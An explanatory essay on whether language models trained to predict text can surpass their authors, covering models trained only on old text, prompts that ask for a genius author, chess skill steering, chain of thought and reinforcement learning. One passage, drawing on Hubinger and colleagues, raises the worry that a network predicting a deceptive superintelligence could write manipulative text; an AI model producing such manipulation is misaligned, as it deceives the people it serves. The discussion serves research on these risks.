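A predictor that always selects the best author for each question answers as well as that author. Choosing this way between the lawyer and the cryptographer would give it a score of 90%. Over a wide range of subjects, it would far outperform any individual. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is equally competent at cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. On cryptography alone, selection can't make it better than the best cryptographer.

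### Facts that no single author knew

The facts needed to answer a question can also be spread among authors. One author may know which town a painter was born in, and another may know who governs that town, while neither knows who governs the painter's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues call a model's ability to answer such questions skill generalization.

Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts, each from an author who knew one area. They added 80,000 combined facts where a single author knew both halves, to show the model what the questions looked like. Then they asked for combinations that no author could have given. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, such as answering with the name that appears most often in facts of that kind. It could complete nearly all the single facts, so it usually had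 learned both halves but failed to combine them.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined facts in the training text, but the supply of combined facts is limited because each author knows only so many. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the middle step (the town, in the example) before its answer, a method known as chain of thought, raised accuracy to over 60%. Chain of thought helped because each step was then a question that some author could answer, and Abreu and colleagues point out that it turns the problem back into one of selection.

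In principle, this route can take a model further than voting or selection, since the model could reach any conclusion that follows from facts that different people have published. In practice, it has to find the right facts among millions and get each step right, and even two steps were hard for this model. This route can't produce conclusions that don't follow from what the authors wrote. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery.

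### Models that have read only old text

The obvious way to test whether a model can make discoveries is to ask it for something that nobody knew when its authors wrote. A modern model's training data already covers past discoveries, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling the model to act as if its training had ended earlier doesn't reliably remove that knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models only on text from before a set date.

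One of the largest language models trained only on old text is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They propose similar tests using inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier, but haven't yet reported any results from them.

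Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text can learn to program. They showed the models a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, though their performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. No author in its training text had written any Python, but a mathematician from 1930 who saw the same examples could probably have made the same change.

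They also measured talkie's surprise per character on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a weak test of foresight, because descriptions of later events also use names and words that a reader in 1930 wouldn't know. Talkie's answers about the future sound like guesses by the writers it learned from. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

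A model that goes beyond its training text can also write fluent nonsense. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that explained the internet and Bitcoin in flawless grammar but got both completely wrong. It described the internet as a matter of manufacturing quotas, in the language of Qing dynasty officials, and explained Bitcoin through ancient rituals involving jade.

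Later knowledge also leaks into these models through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, even though its answers express doubt that such a war will happen. If a model like this produced general relativity, the first thing to check would be whether its training data included the theory. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking its model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got in. GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, was meant to be trained only on text from before 1900. According to the notes published with *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version was trained on some later text, so its developer trained another without it.

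GPT-1900 comes closest to Hassabis's test. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer gave it evidence that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why. Because of that training, even a good answer would not show what prediction alone can do. Whoever chose the evidence also knew which observations had overturned the old physics, while physicists around 1900 had to find that out for themselves.

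Failure on these tests wouldn't prove much either, because the models are small by current standards and their training text is poor. The software that turns scans of old books into text makes many errors. Levine and colleagues found that for the same amount of computing, a model trained on such text got only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. The theorem about averages doesn't settle whether prediction can lead to discovery, since it covers only questions like those in the training text. Chess engines have surpassed human players by playing against themselves, but they learn from wins and losses instead of human writing.

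## What does a model write when asked for an author smarter than anyone who ever wrote?

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that a text predictor could outperform its authors more directly, by predicting someone better than all of them. If the network is good enough, he argued, one can ask it what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and it has a good chance of working that out even though such a person may never have existed. When Patel asked where the network would get that insight, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. In his view, a network can predict people's words well only if it has learned how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. It could then work out what would follow from a combination of characteristics that no real person has. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty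 decent degree".

Some AI alignment researchers argue more broadly that what a predictor can learn is limited by the regularities that all its data together imply, which can go well beyond the best single text. Suppose a thousand villagers record the weather in their diaries each day, and none of them knows anything about storm fronts. A network trained to predict each diary from the others could lower its loss by learning that rain moves from west to east at a certain speed, and it could then forecast rain better than any villager.

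The same researchers acknowledge that such knowledge may be hard to get out of a network. A forecast is easy to get because it looks like an ordinary diary entry ("Rain before noon"). A new theory of storm fronts doesn't resemble anything in the diaries, so to produce one the network would have to predict an author who understood storms, and no villager did. Sutskever's proposal therefore depends on whom a network predicts when the prompt describes somebody who isn't in the data.

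### The prompt as evidence about the author

To a pure predictor, a prompt is the beginning of a document, and what follows depends on who tends to write documents that begin that way. One can treat the prediction as a mixture over kinds of author:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(kind of author | prompt) × P(continuation | kind of author, prompt)

The weight on each kind of author is proportional to the number of documents such authors write, multiplied by the share of those documents that open like the prompt.

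As an invented example, take the prompt "In this paper we prove Goldbach's conjecture." The conjecture says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have tried to prove it since the eighteenth century without success. Suppose the training text contains these documents:

| Kind of author | Documents | Share that open like the prompt | Number that open like the prompt | Weight |
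|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional mathematicians | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4% |
| Novelists | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 19% |
| Cranks who believe they have solved it | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 200 | 77% |

Mathematicians write a hundred times as many documents as cranks, but they get only 4% of the weight because they almost never make this announcement. The ten papers in which they do are also wrong, since nobody has found a proof. A perfect predictor of this collection would nearly always write a faulty proof or a scene in which a character finds a proof, even if the network could prove the conjecture.

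A single continuation settles on one of the three kinds of author rather than blending them, because each sampled sentence becomes part of the prompt for the next. Suppose one crank in 10 opens by complaining that the establishment has ignored their work, compared with one novelist in 1,000 and one mathematician in 10,000. If the model samples such an opening, the weight on cranks rises to 99.7%, and the model will almost certainly write the rest of the paper as a crank would.

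Words that make a serious author more likely have the opposite effect. If the prompt also names a leading journal, and that name appears in five of the mathematicians' ten papers but in only one crank's document and one novelist's, the weight on mathematicians rises to 71%. The continuation would then usually read like professional mathematics. But the journal's name gives no hint about how to prove the conjecture, so whether the proof is sound still depends on the network's ability.

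In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tried a prompt of this type on a version of GPT-3.5. The prompt was only a heading, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which is the unsolved problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The model continued that there was unfortunately no single solution. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that a full solution would follow. Hubinger and colleagues warn that nobody can tell from this whether the model was making its best attempt or only writing something that claimed to be a solution. The model had also been trained further after text prediction, so it wasn't a clean example of a pure predictor.

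They conclude that if a network predicts documents that could exist today, it will write what today's authors could plausibly have written, even when a prompt asks for more than anyone can do. Any superhuman ability it had would then stay hidden.

### Four things the model could write

If a prompt describes an author who is clearly smarter than anyone who wrote the training text, a predictor might write like the closest real kind of author. Asked for a physicist with an IQ of 300, it would write like a leading physicist, because real pages that praise a physicist's genius usually go on to discuss or quote a leading physicist. This is likely when many people in the data nearly fit the description. Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar when they asked GPT-3.5 for text from a future year. It tended to write as if from the present, and even used "today" to mean the present rather than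 the date it had been given.

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a forum essay on whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves ("foom" is slang for that), argues that a base model would never go beyond real authors. It imagines a network large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, and claims that after training on text alone the network still wouldn't do so, because nobody with an IQ over 200 has written anything. On the usual scale, where scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 160 occurs in about one person in 32,000 and an IQ of 200 in about one in 76 billion. The essay does allow one superhuman ability. A strong enough base model could produce, in a single pass, text as good as the scientific papers and Wikipedia articles that groups of people write slowly, with much debate and many rounds of editing.

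The second possibility is that the model writes fiction about genius. People far cleverer than anyone alive appear mainly in novels, films and comics, so a text that describes its author this way most likely comes from a storyteller. The forum essay says that film characters introduced as geniuses always make the same predictable mistakes, and concludes that people of ordinary intelligence are very bad at imagining what someone much cleverer would do. A model predicting such a storyteller would copy these bad guesses. It would write convincing signs of genius, such as impatience and long equations, but the equations would not need to be correct.

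A model is more likely to write fiction when the prompt lacks the details found in real documents. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' joke as well as a real book. They also asked GPT-3.5 whether newspaper extracts were authentic. It often rejected extracts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. Its judgements were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report on American midterm elections dated to years that have none. The researchers concluded, with little confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

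A predictor could also write like an AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by outstanding people, while one in 2022 was almost certainly played by computers. The more often AI produces the best work in a field, the more a request for excellent work suggests an AI author. The researchers found a sign of this in an essay on the future of AI by GPT-3.5, which ended by stating that "an AI writer" was its author. When they instead put "This article was written by" before the essay was generated, the model filled in a human name, Sophia.

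An AI author would not necessarily write better than a human one. A network trained on chess engines' games can learn to predict strong play, up to the limit of its own ability. For something no AI has yet done, the network has only ordinary chatbot prose and science fiction's superintelligent computers to imitate. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the science fiction, because a network that predicts a deceptive superintelligence could write manipulative text even if the network is much less capable than the character.

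In a comment under *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, one reader suggested making the network predict itself. A network with an accurate picture of the world would know that it knows more than people do, and might therefore write as an author with that knowledge. The commenter admitted that this prediction could be self-fulfilling. Hubinger and colleagues explain that this is a problem because whatever the network writes is then a correct prediction, so the prediction task no longer favours a good answer over a bad one.

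The remaining possibility, which Sutskever described, is that the network works out what a better author would do and does it. According to the forum essay, it is easy to predict that a cleverer person will solve the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes, and fairly easy to predict that they will reliably solve problems that others solve only occasionally. It is much harder to predict solutions to problems that nobody in the data could solve. It is harder still to predict how several such abilities would work together, or what a genius would know after growing up among equals and learning from teachers just as clever. The writer guesses that text by people with IQs up to 160 would let a network extrapolate to 180 probably, 200 maybe, and 220 perhaps, and uses 240 as a generous figure. No measurement supports these numbers.

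A reply to the essay applies Yudkowsky's point about research results to social media posts, arguing that predicting next year's posts well would take a better understanding of politics and economics than any person has. Even if a network had that understanding, a prompt about a genius might not bring it out. The network could use it to predict events and still give the genius an ordinary person's opinions.

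The extrapolation succeeds only if the network can work out the better answer itself. Describing a wiser author changes what the network tries to predict but not its weights, so a network that can't tell which of two proofs is sound can only guess, even when it writes as the wiser author. The forum essay describes the same limit in terms of computation: the characters a network simulates can't have more computing capacity than the network uses to predict them. Asking for more may still help within that limit. Hubinger and colleagues say that asking for greater abilities than a model has will often bring out the most it can do, though they advise against it on safety grounds. They also put an upper limit on safe requests, because if a task is beyond any human society one could imagine, the network will predict that an AI did it.

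A network is therefore most likely to truly extrapolate when it is already competent at the task and its training text shows the quality of the work rising steadily with the author's ability. Chess ratings come close to this, because every extra hundred points goes with slightly better moves. In philosophy, few texts carry a reliable measure of how good they are, so a network asked for a wiser philosopher has much less to extrapolate from.

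### When the text gives the ending first

Another argument for superhuman prediction doesn't need an imaginary author. Writers often state an outcome before the steps that led to it. A textbook states a theorem before its proof, and a chess database can list a game's result above its moves. A good enough predictor that has read that White won must then predict moves that lead to that win.

Hubinger and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this with an example about buried treasure. Someone who learns that people will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow can infer that it is in the ground today. Information about a later event changes what one should believe about earlier ones, even though events run forwards in time.

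For a chess move, the rule is:

P(move | White won) is proportional to P(move) × P(White wins | move)

Suppose that in some position, players like White make a quiet move 98% of the time and find a deep combination 2% of the time. The combination always wins. The quiet move wins only if Black then makes a mistake, which a weak player does 70% of the time. White therefore wins 70.6% of games, 2% through the combination and 68.6% through the quiet move, so the combination accounts for only 2.8% of White's wins. Knowing that White won barely improves the prediction, because Black's mistake could explain the win as well as White's skill could.

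Now suppose the heading shows that Black was a strong engine, which errs after the quiet move only 1% of the time. The combination then accounts for 67% of White's wins (0.02 out of 0.0298). A program that sampled from this predictor would find the combination about two times in three, compared with one time in fifty for the players it learned from. So the argument is sound in principle, provided that the stated outcome is hard to reach without excellent play.

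The calculation holds only if the predictor knows the combination wins. If it can't follow the combination and gives both moves the same 1% chance of beating the engine, the combination stays at 2% regardless of the heading. The heading gives the outcome, but the network must still evaluate the moves. Proponents sometimes describe an extreme case, a list that gives each computation's output before its input. A perfect predictor of such a list could solve a huge range of problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with the primes. Nobody expects a real network to come close to this.

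The heading must also be reliable. Chess databases rarely give the wrong result, so a result restricts which moves could follow. Papers that announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture have all been wrong so far, and a predictor that has learned this will not treat "we prove" as evidence that a valid proof follows. A heading that reports a person beating a strong engine is also unreliable, because the person may have cheated with another engine or someone may have made the game up.

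Asking for a good outcome can also select for luck instead of skill. Suppose a game offers a safe move that always scores 5 and a gamble that scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Every recorded game that scored 10 contains the gamble, so a perfect predictor asked for a score of 10 will gamble every time. It will score 1 on average, although the safe move would have scored 5.

### Asking for more skill in chess

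Chess files often list the players' ratings above the moves, so a network trained on them can receive a rating as part of its prompt. Maia-2, the chess network described earlier, shows that a higher rating in the input can bring out skill a network learned from strong players. But it was given only high ratings that real players had. A direct test of Sutskever's claim would train a network only on the games and ratings of weak players, then prompt it to play at a rating higher than any of theirs.

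Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, changed how well a network played without using any words or ratings. He trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict 16 million Lichess games character by character, from text that never mentioned the players' ratings. A simple classifier trained on the larger network's internal states could then tell players rated under 1550 from players rated over 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same type of classifier on a network with random weights. Training on prediction had therefore taught the network to estimate the players' skill, as one would expect if that estimate lowers the loss.

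Karvonen averaged the internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a list of numbers that points from weak play towards strong play. He added it to the network's internal states while it played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, which he puts at a rating of around 1300, and subtracted it in other games. He did the same with games that began with 20 random moves. These are the percentages of games that the networks won:

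| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million parameters, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The large gains came in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen thinks these games look like games between very weak players, so the network predicts more weak play, and the added skill cancels its low estimate of the players. From a normal start, the networks gained only a few points. They were probably already playing close to their best, because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, which Karvonen thinks is above what the networks can manage.

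The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can play far below its ability when the preceding text suggests a weak author. It provides little evidence about whether a predictor can surpass its authors, because these networks were weaker than the average player they had learned from. Karvonen reports that when he added too much of the skill direction, the network began to write illegal moves and random characters instead of playing better. A written description of a stronger player might work where this crude change to the network's internal states failed.

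### Asking for a higher score

Decision Transformer, a 2021 system, applied the same idea to video games and simulated robots. Its developers trained a network on recorded attempts at a task, with the total score still to come in that attempt listed before each action. The network learned to predict the action from the situation and that score. To use it, they entered the score they wanted and let the network predict actions, relying on the score coming before the action in the sequence.

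In the simplest example, the network was trained on random walks over a small map. When asked for the shortest route, it could produce shorter paths than a random walker typically would. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the developers also asked for scores above the best in the data and reported that the system could sometimes extrapolate.

If nobody in the data ever reached the requested score from a given situation, the records contain no action to copy, so the network's response depends on how it generalises. The same is true of a language model asked to write as an unprecedented genius. Generalising is easier in a game because every attempt has an accurate score and good attempts differ from bad ones in a consistent way, such as taking a shorter path or surviving longer. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to supporting Sutskever, but only for narrow tasks in which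 a single number measures success. It doesn't show that a language model could do the same when asked for "great insight".

### Naming an expert

Chatbot users often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. Users of early GPT models reported that asking how a super-smart AI would answer could turn a wrong answer into a right one. This makes sense for a pure predictor, which would otherwise have reproduced an ordinary person's mistake. Evidence from newer models is less encouraging. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compares answers on two tests with and without an expert description in the prompt.

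One test was MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. Expert descriptions lowered accuracy in all four groups of subjects, and the overall score fell to 68.0%. The shortest description reduced accuracy the least. The other test was MT-Bench, in which a judge scores open-ended answers out of ten. Long expert descriptions raised scores in five of its eight categories, most in extracting information from a text (by 0.65 points) and in science and engineering (by 0.60). They lowered scores in coding by 0.65, humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10.

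The researchers argue that a model learns its facts and basic reasoning during text prediction, and that extra instructions in the prompt can interfere with using them. The results also fit the view that describing a model as an expert can't supply knowledge it lacks. The description may lead the model to write in a more suitable form, which a judge can reward, but form earns no credit on a multiple-choice exam. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so the smaller differences in its scores could be due to chance.

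Expert personas are a weak test of extrapolation, because the training text is already full of experts. Chat models have also been further trained to answer questions well, so there may be no weaker default author for the expert to replace. The study does count against the simpler hope that a model will use more of its knowledge if the prompt mentions a sufficiently clever person. On MMLU, where each question has one right answer, the models did better when the prompt mentioned no one.

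## What do thinking time and reinforcement learning add to prediction?

A prompt that describes a genius changes whom a network tries to predict, but the network still does a fixed amount of computation for each token, passing the text through its layers once before giving its probabilities. A human author who takes three hours over a page of 600 tokens has 18 seconds for each one on average, and can spend an hour on the sentence that matters most. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a rap battle, which a person may take an hour to write but a model has to predict on the fly.

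A finished page also leaves out most of the work that produced it. *Process vs. Product*, an essay on what models can't learn from finished text, points out that GPT-4 was probably trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories but not on any account of how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. Doyle presumably knew who the culprit was before he wrote the first clue. To predict that clue well, a model has to guess where the story is going without Doyle's notes or abandoned drafts.

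### What a single pass rules out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer works on the results of the one below. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the calculation can't have more steps than the layers can carry out. A model can get past this limit by writing a chain of thought, because each new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack and the calculation can continue for as long as the model keeps writing. Giving the model more text to read doesn't lift the limit, because the network processes the tokens of that text in parallel.

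According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems with gates that count how many of their inputs are on, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in time that also grows as a power of that length. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, writing them barely helps.

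Most computer scientists believe that P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a predictor limited to one pass cannot predict some text that was easy for its author to produce. Suppose a web page prints a program and then the number it produced after a million steps, each depending on the last. The author only had to run the program. The program determines the number, so the number's entropy is zero, but a predictor that must answer at once may have a loss there that no amount of training can remove.

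*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without relying on unproven assumptions, that writing down intermediate results can greatly reduce the number of parameters a transformer needs. The task is a chain of lookups, such as finding a patient's ward in one list, the ward's doctor in the next, and the doctor's telephone number in a third. For any fixed number of layers, there is a chain that a single-layer transformer can follow with very few parameters if it writes down each result. A transformer with that many layers needs far more parameters to answer without writing down the intermediate results, and the number grows as a power of the input's length.

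Depth doesn't explain every failure, though. *Process vs. Product* reports that GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. Fixed-depth circuits with counting gates can multiply numbers of any length, so a network could in principle do this in a single pass. It's more likely that GPT-4 hadn't learned a good procedure in training, since most pages that contain a product show only the result.

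### Christiano's distinction

A pure predictor can get more thinking time by imitating people who reason in writing. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write or by predicting it.

He proposed a test in which a model uses two methods to forecast the outcome of a news story. First, it predicts the outcome directly. Then, with the same weights, it predicts what a person would write while working out step by step what will happen, and that person's conclusion is taken as the forecast. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps, which lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people.

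If the direct forecast is better, the model has picked up knowledge of the world because that knowledge lowered its loss, and perhaps no person ever had it. Human ability would not limit the growth of this kind of knowledge. If the imitated reasoning is better, the model depends on methods that people have written down. It might apply them faster than any person and to more facts, but it would have no obvious source of better methods, so its reasoning would tend to level off near the standard of the people it copies.

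Christiano thought that direct prediction and imitating human steps each had advantages. A model has a great deal of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he expected imitating human steps to be more useful for most economically valuable tasks. A nearly perfect predictor would hardly need those steps, except for the little extra computation they provide, but he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone built such a predictor.

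*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that allow a rough version of his comparison. The model tested had 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason from text written by a stronger model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it scored 48.4% when it answered directly and 68.9% when it reasoned first. On graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, reasoning raised its score from 32.0% to 36.1%. But on mathematical text, with the easiest tokens left out, it guessed the next token correctly 41.6% of the time when it answered directly and 3.3% of the time when it reasoned first.

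People work through exam questions in writing, so the model had steps to copy. Hardly anyone writes down why they expect one word rather than another, so when predicting words the model could use its knowledge only directly. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning had shaped the reasoning that this model copied, and some of the 3.3% may reflect confusion about an unfamiliar task.

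### Training a model to think before it predicts

A model might discover for itself reasoning steps that help predict ordinary text but are missing from its training data. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Quiet-STaR* with a 7-billion-parameter model and ordinary web text. After every token, the model wrote a short hidden thought and then predicted what followed. Training reinforced thoughts that made the real continuation more probable than the average thought did. Predictions improved most on tokens that were hard to predict, and longer thoughts helped more.

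Zelikman and colleagues point out that, in principle, thoughts give no advantage to a model that already has the right probabilities. Thoughts help real networks because they break a calculation that is too long for one pass into shorter ones.

Dong and colleagues used a simpler reward. Their model reasoned about the next token, made one guess, and got 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They trained it on solutions to 4,428 competition mathematics problems. It then predicted such text more accurately than the same model had without thinking, and about as accurately as a model more than twice its size. They tested it only on text from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on novels or news.

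Unlike log loss, this reward is highest when the model always outputs the most likely token. In the chess position where players choose the good move 50% of the time, it would train the model to guess that move every time.

The reward used by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, stays closer to log loss:

reward = log₂ p(next token | text, thought) − log₂ p(next token | text)

The second probability comes from a slightly older copy of the network, which predicts without generating a thought first. A thought that raises the probability of the real next token from 1/8 to 1/2 gets a reward of 2 bits, and a thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward. The average reward equals the reduction in log loss. The method needs no answer key, so it works on any text.

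The table gives the main results. The rows use different tests and can't be compared with one another.

| Method | Model | What was measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | 7 billion parameters | School word problems | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Quiet-STaR | 7 billion | Common-sense questions | 36.3% | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | 14 billion | Next token guessed correctly (easiest set) | 41.6% | 45.1% |
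| Reinforcement Pre-Training | 14 billion | Next token guessed correctly (hardest set) | 20.4% | 23.8% |
| RLP | 1.7 billion | Average of mathematics and science tests | 30.3% | 36.0% |
| RLP | 12 billion | Average of mathematics and science tests | 42.8% | 61.3% |

Part of the gain from RLP disappears with further training. After all versions of the smaller model had gone through the same further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, the RLP version scored 42.5%, compared with 39.3% for the version without it. The larger model's score on MMLU, an academic exam, rose from 54% to 79% after a very small amount of RLP training. So little text can't have taught it the answers to another quarter of the exam, and most of that gain probably came from better use of what it already knew. But its score on one set of competition problems fell from 71% to 57%.

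Dong and colleagues also gave a second copy of their model ordinary next-token training on the same competition solutions. Its score on 200 other problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, while the copy that had learned to think before predicting scored 56.3%. The likely reason is that published solutions leave out the false starts, so the second copy learned to write like someone who already knows the answer.

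*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the idea from the next token to the next passage. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model insert thoughts into ordinary documents. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to write such thoughts and improved them through reinforcement learning. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, it averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% for a model that skipped the earlier stages. Since the stronger model wrote the first thoughts, some of that gain comes from distillation.

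All these methods use reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching what an author wrote, and they let it remove loss that a single pass can't. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues stopped rewarding that match. A stronger model compared several continuations of a document, including the author's own, and training favoured whichever it judged best, so the stronger model set the standard instead of the author.

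### Matching human moves and winning games

The board game Go offers the clearest comparison between training a system to match people and rewarding it for results. DeepMind's first AlphaGo began as a predictor. According to *Process vs. Product*, its network trained on 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict their choice 57% of the time. It then improved by playing thousands of games against itself.

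AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned which moves win without seeing any human games. In their 2017 paper on the system, David Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day of training. On this evidence, better prediction of experts doesn't guarantee better play, even when the architecture is the same.

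Go suits reinforcement learning because the rules decide who won and a computer can easily play millions of games. *Process vs. Product* asks how anyone would score a million machine-written novels. Learning from reward is also slow, since a whole game or solution may receive a single reward, while text gives a training signal at every word.

Developers have mostly applied reinforcement learning to language models using problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, the program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the solutions that succeeded. The results depend heavily on the base model's abilities. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and developers sample eight solutions, the chance that any of them succeeds is 0.08%, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats next-token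 training as setting the starting point from which reinforcement learning explores, and tries to reshape that training to support the exploration.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) challenged the common belief that reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. The researchers let base models and their reinforcement-trained versions attempt each problem many times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them with many.

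For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The training made the model more reliable, raising its average success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 45%, but it also narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. Given 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and has a 98% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

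The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning of the trained models. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally and fell far short of the base models' potential. Distillation did add new patterns of reasoning, because its training text came from a different model. The researchers concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning achieves. If so, reinforcement learning is another way to bring out abilities that sharper sampling also brings out.

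Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts gets the right answer can overstate a base model's ability. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a fair count requires checking the reasoning as well as the final number.

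Whether a solution already lies within a model's range is hard to define, because sampling at temperature 1 gives every possible text some probability. A Go network with random weights can also produce every winning move, but nobody would say it can play. Self-play turned such a network into the strongest Go player in the world, so reinforcement learning can create ability. The open question is whether it does so in practice for language models, starting from a base model and using the amount of training that developers can afford.

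NVIDIA researchers answered yes in a May 2025 paper, *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also answers yes. A curriculum is a choice of which problems a model practises and when. In the one-in-10,000 example, practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on a hard one until eight attempts often include a success.

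On the other side, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) has a chapter entitled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Verma's runs used one or a few graphics processors, so they are weak evidence about what large companies can do. The April 2025 paper is better evidence about typical training runs of its time than about reinforcement learning in general, because longer and broader training in *ProRL* gave a different answer.

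### Silver and Sutton's case against imitation

Also in April 2025, Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that imitating people can bring a system to a competent human level in many subjects but probably can't take it further in important ones. Existing human text can't contain valuable new insights, such as theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these go beyond what people already understand. They added that the best human data in mathematics, coding and science was close to running out.

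They also thought that a system that imitates people picks up their mistaken ways of thinking. One that copied the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one that copied the thinkers of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get past the assumptions of its time, a system has to make predictions, act and see what happens. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a computer checking the steps.

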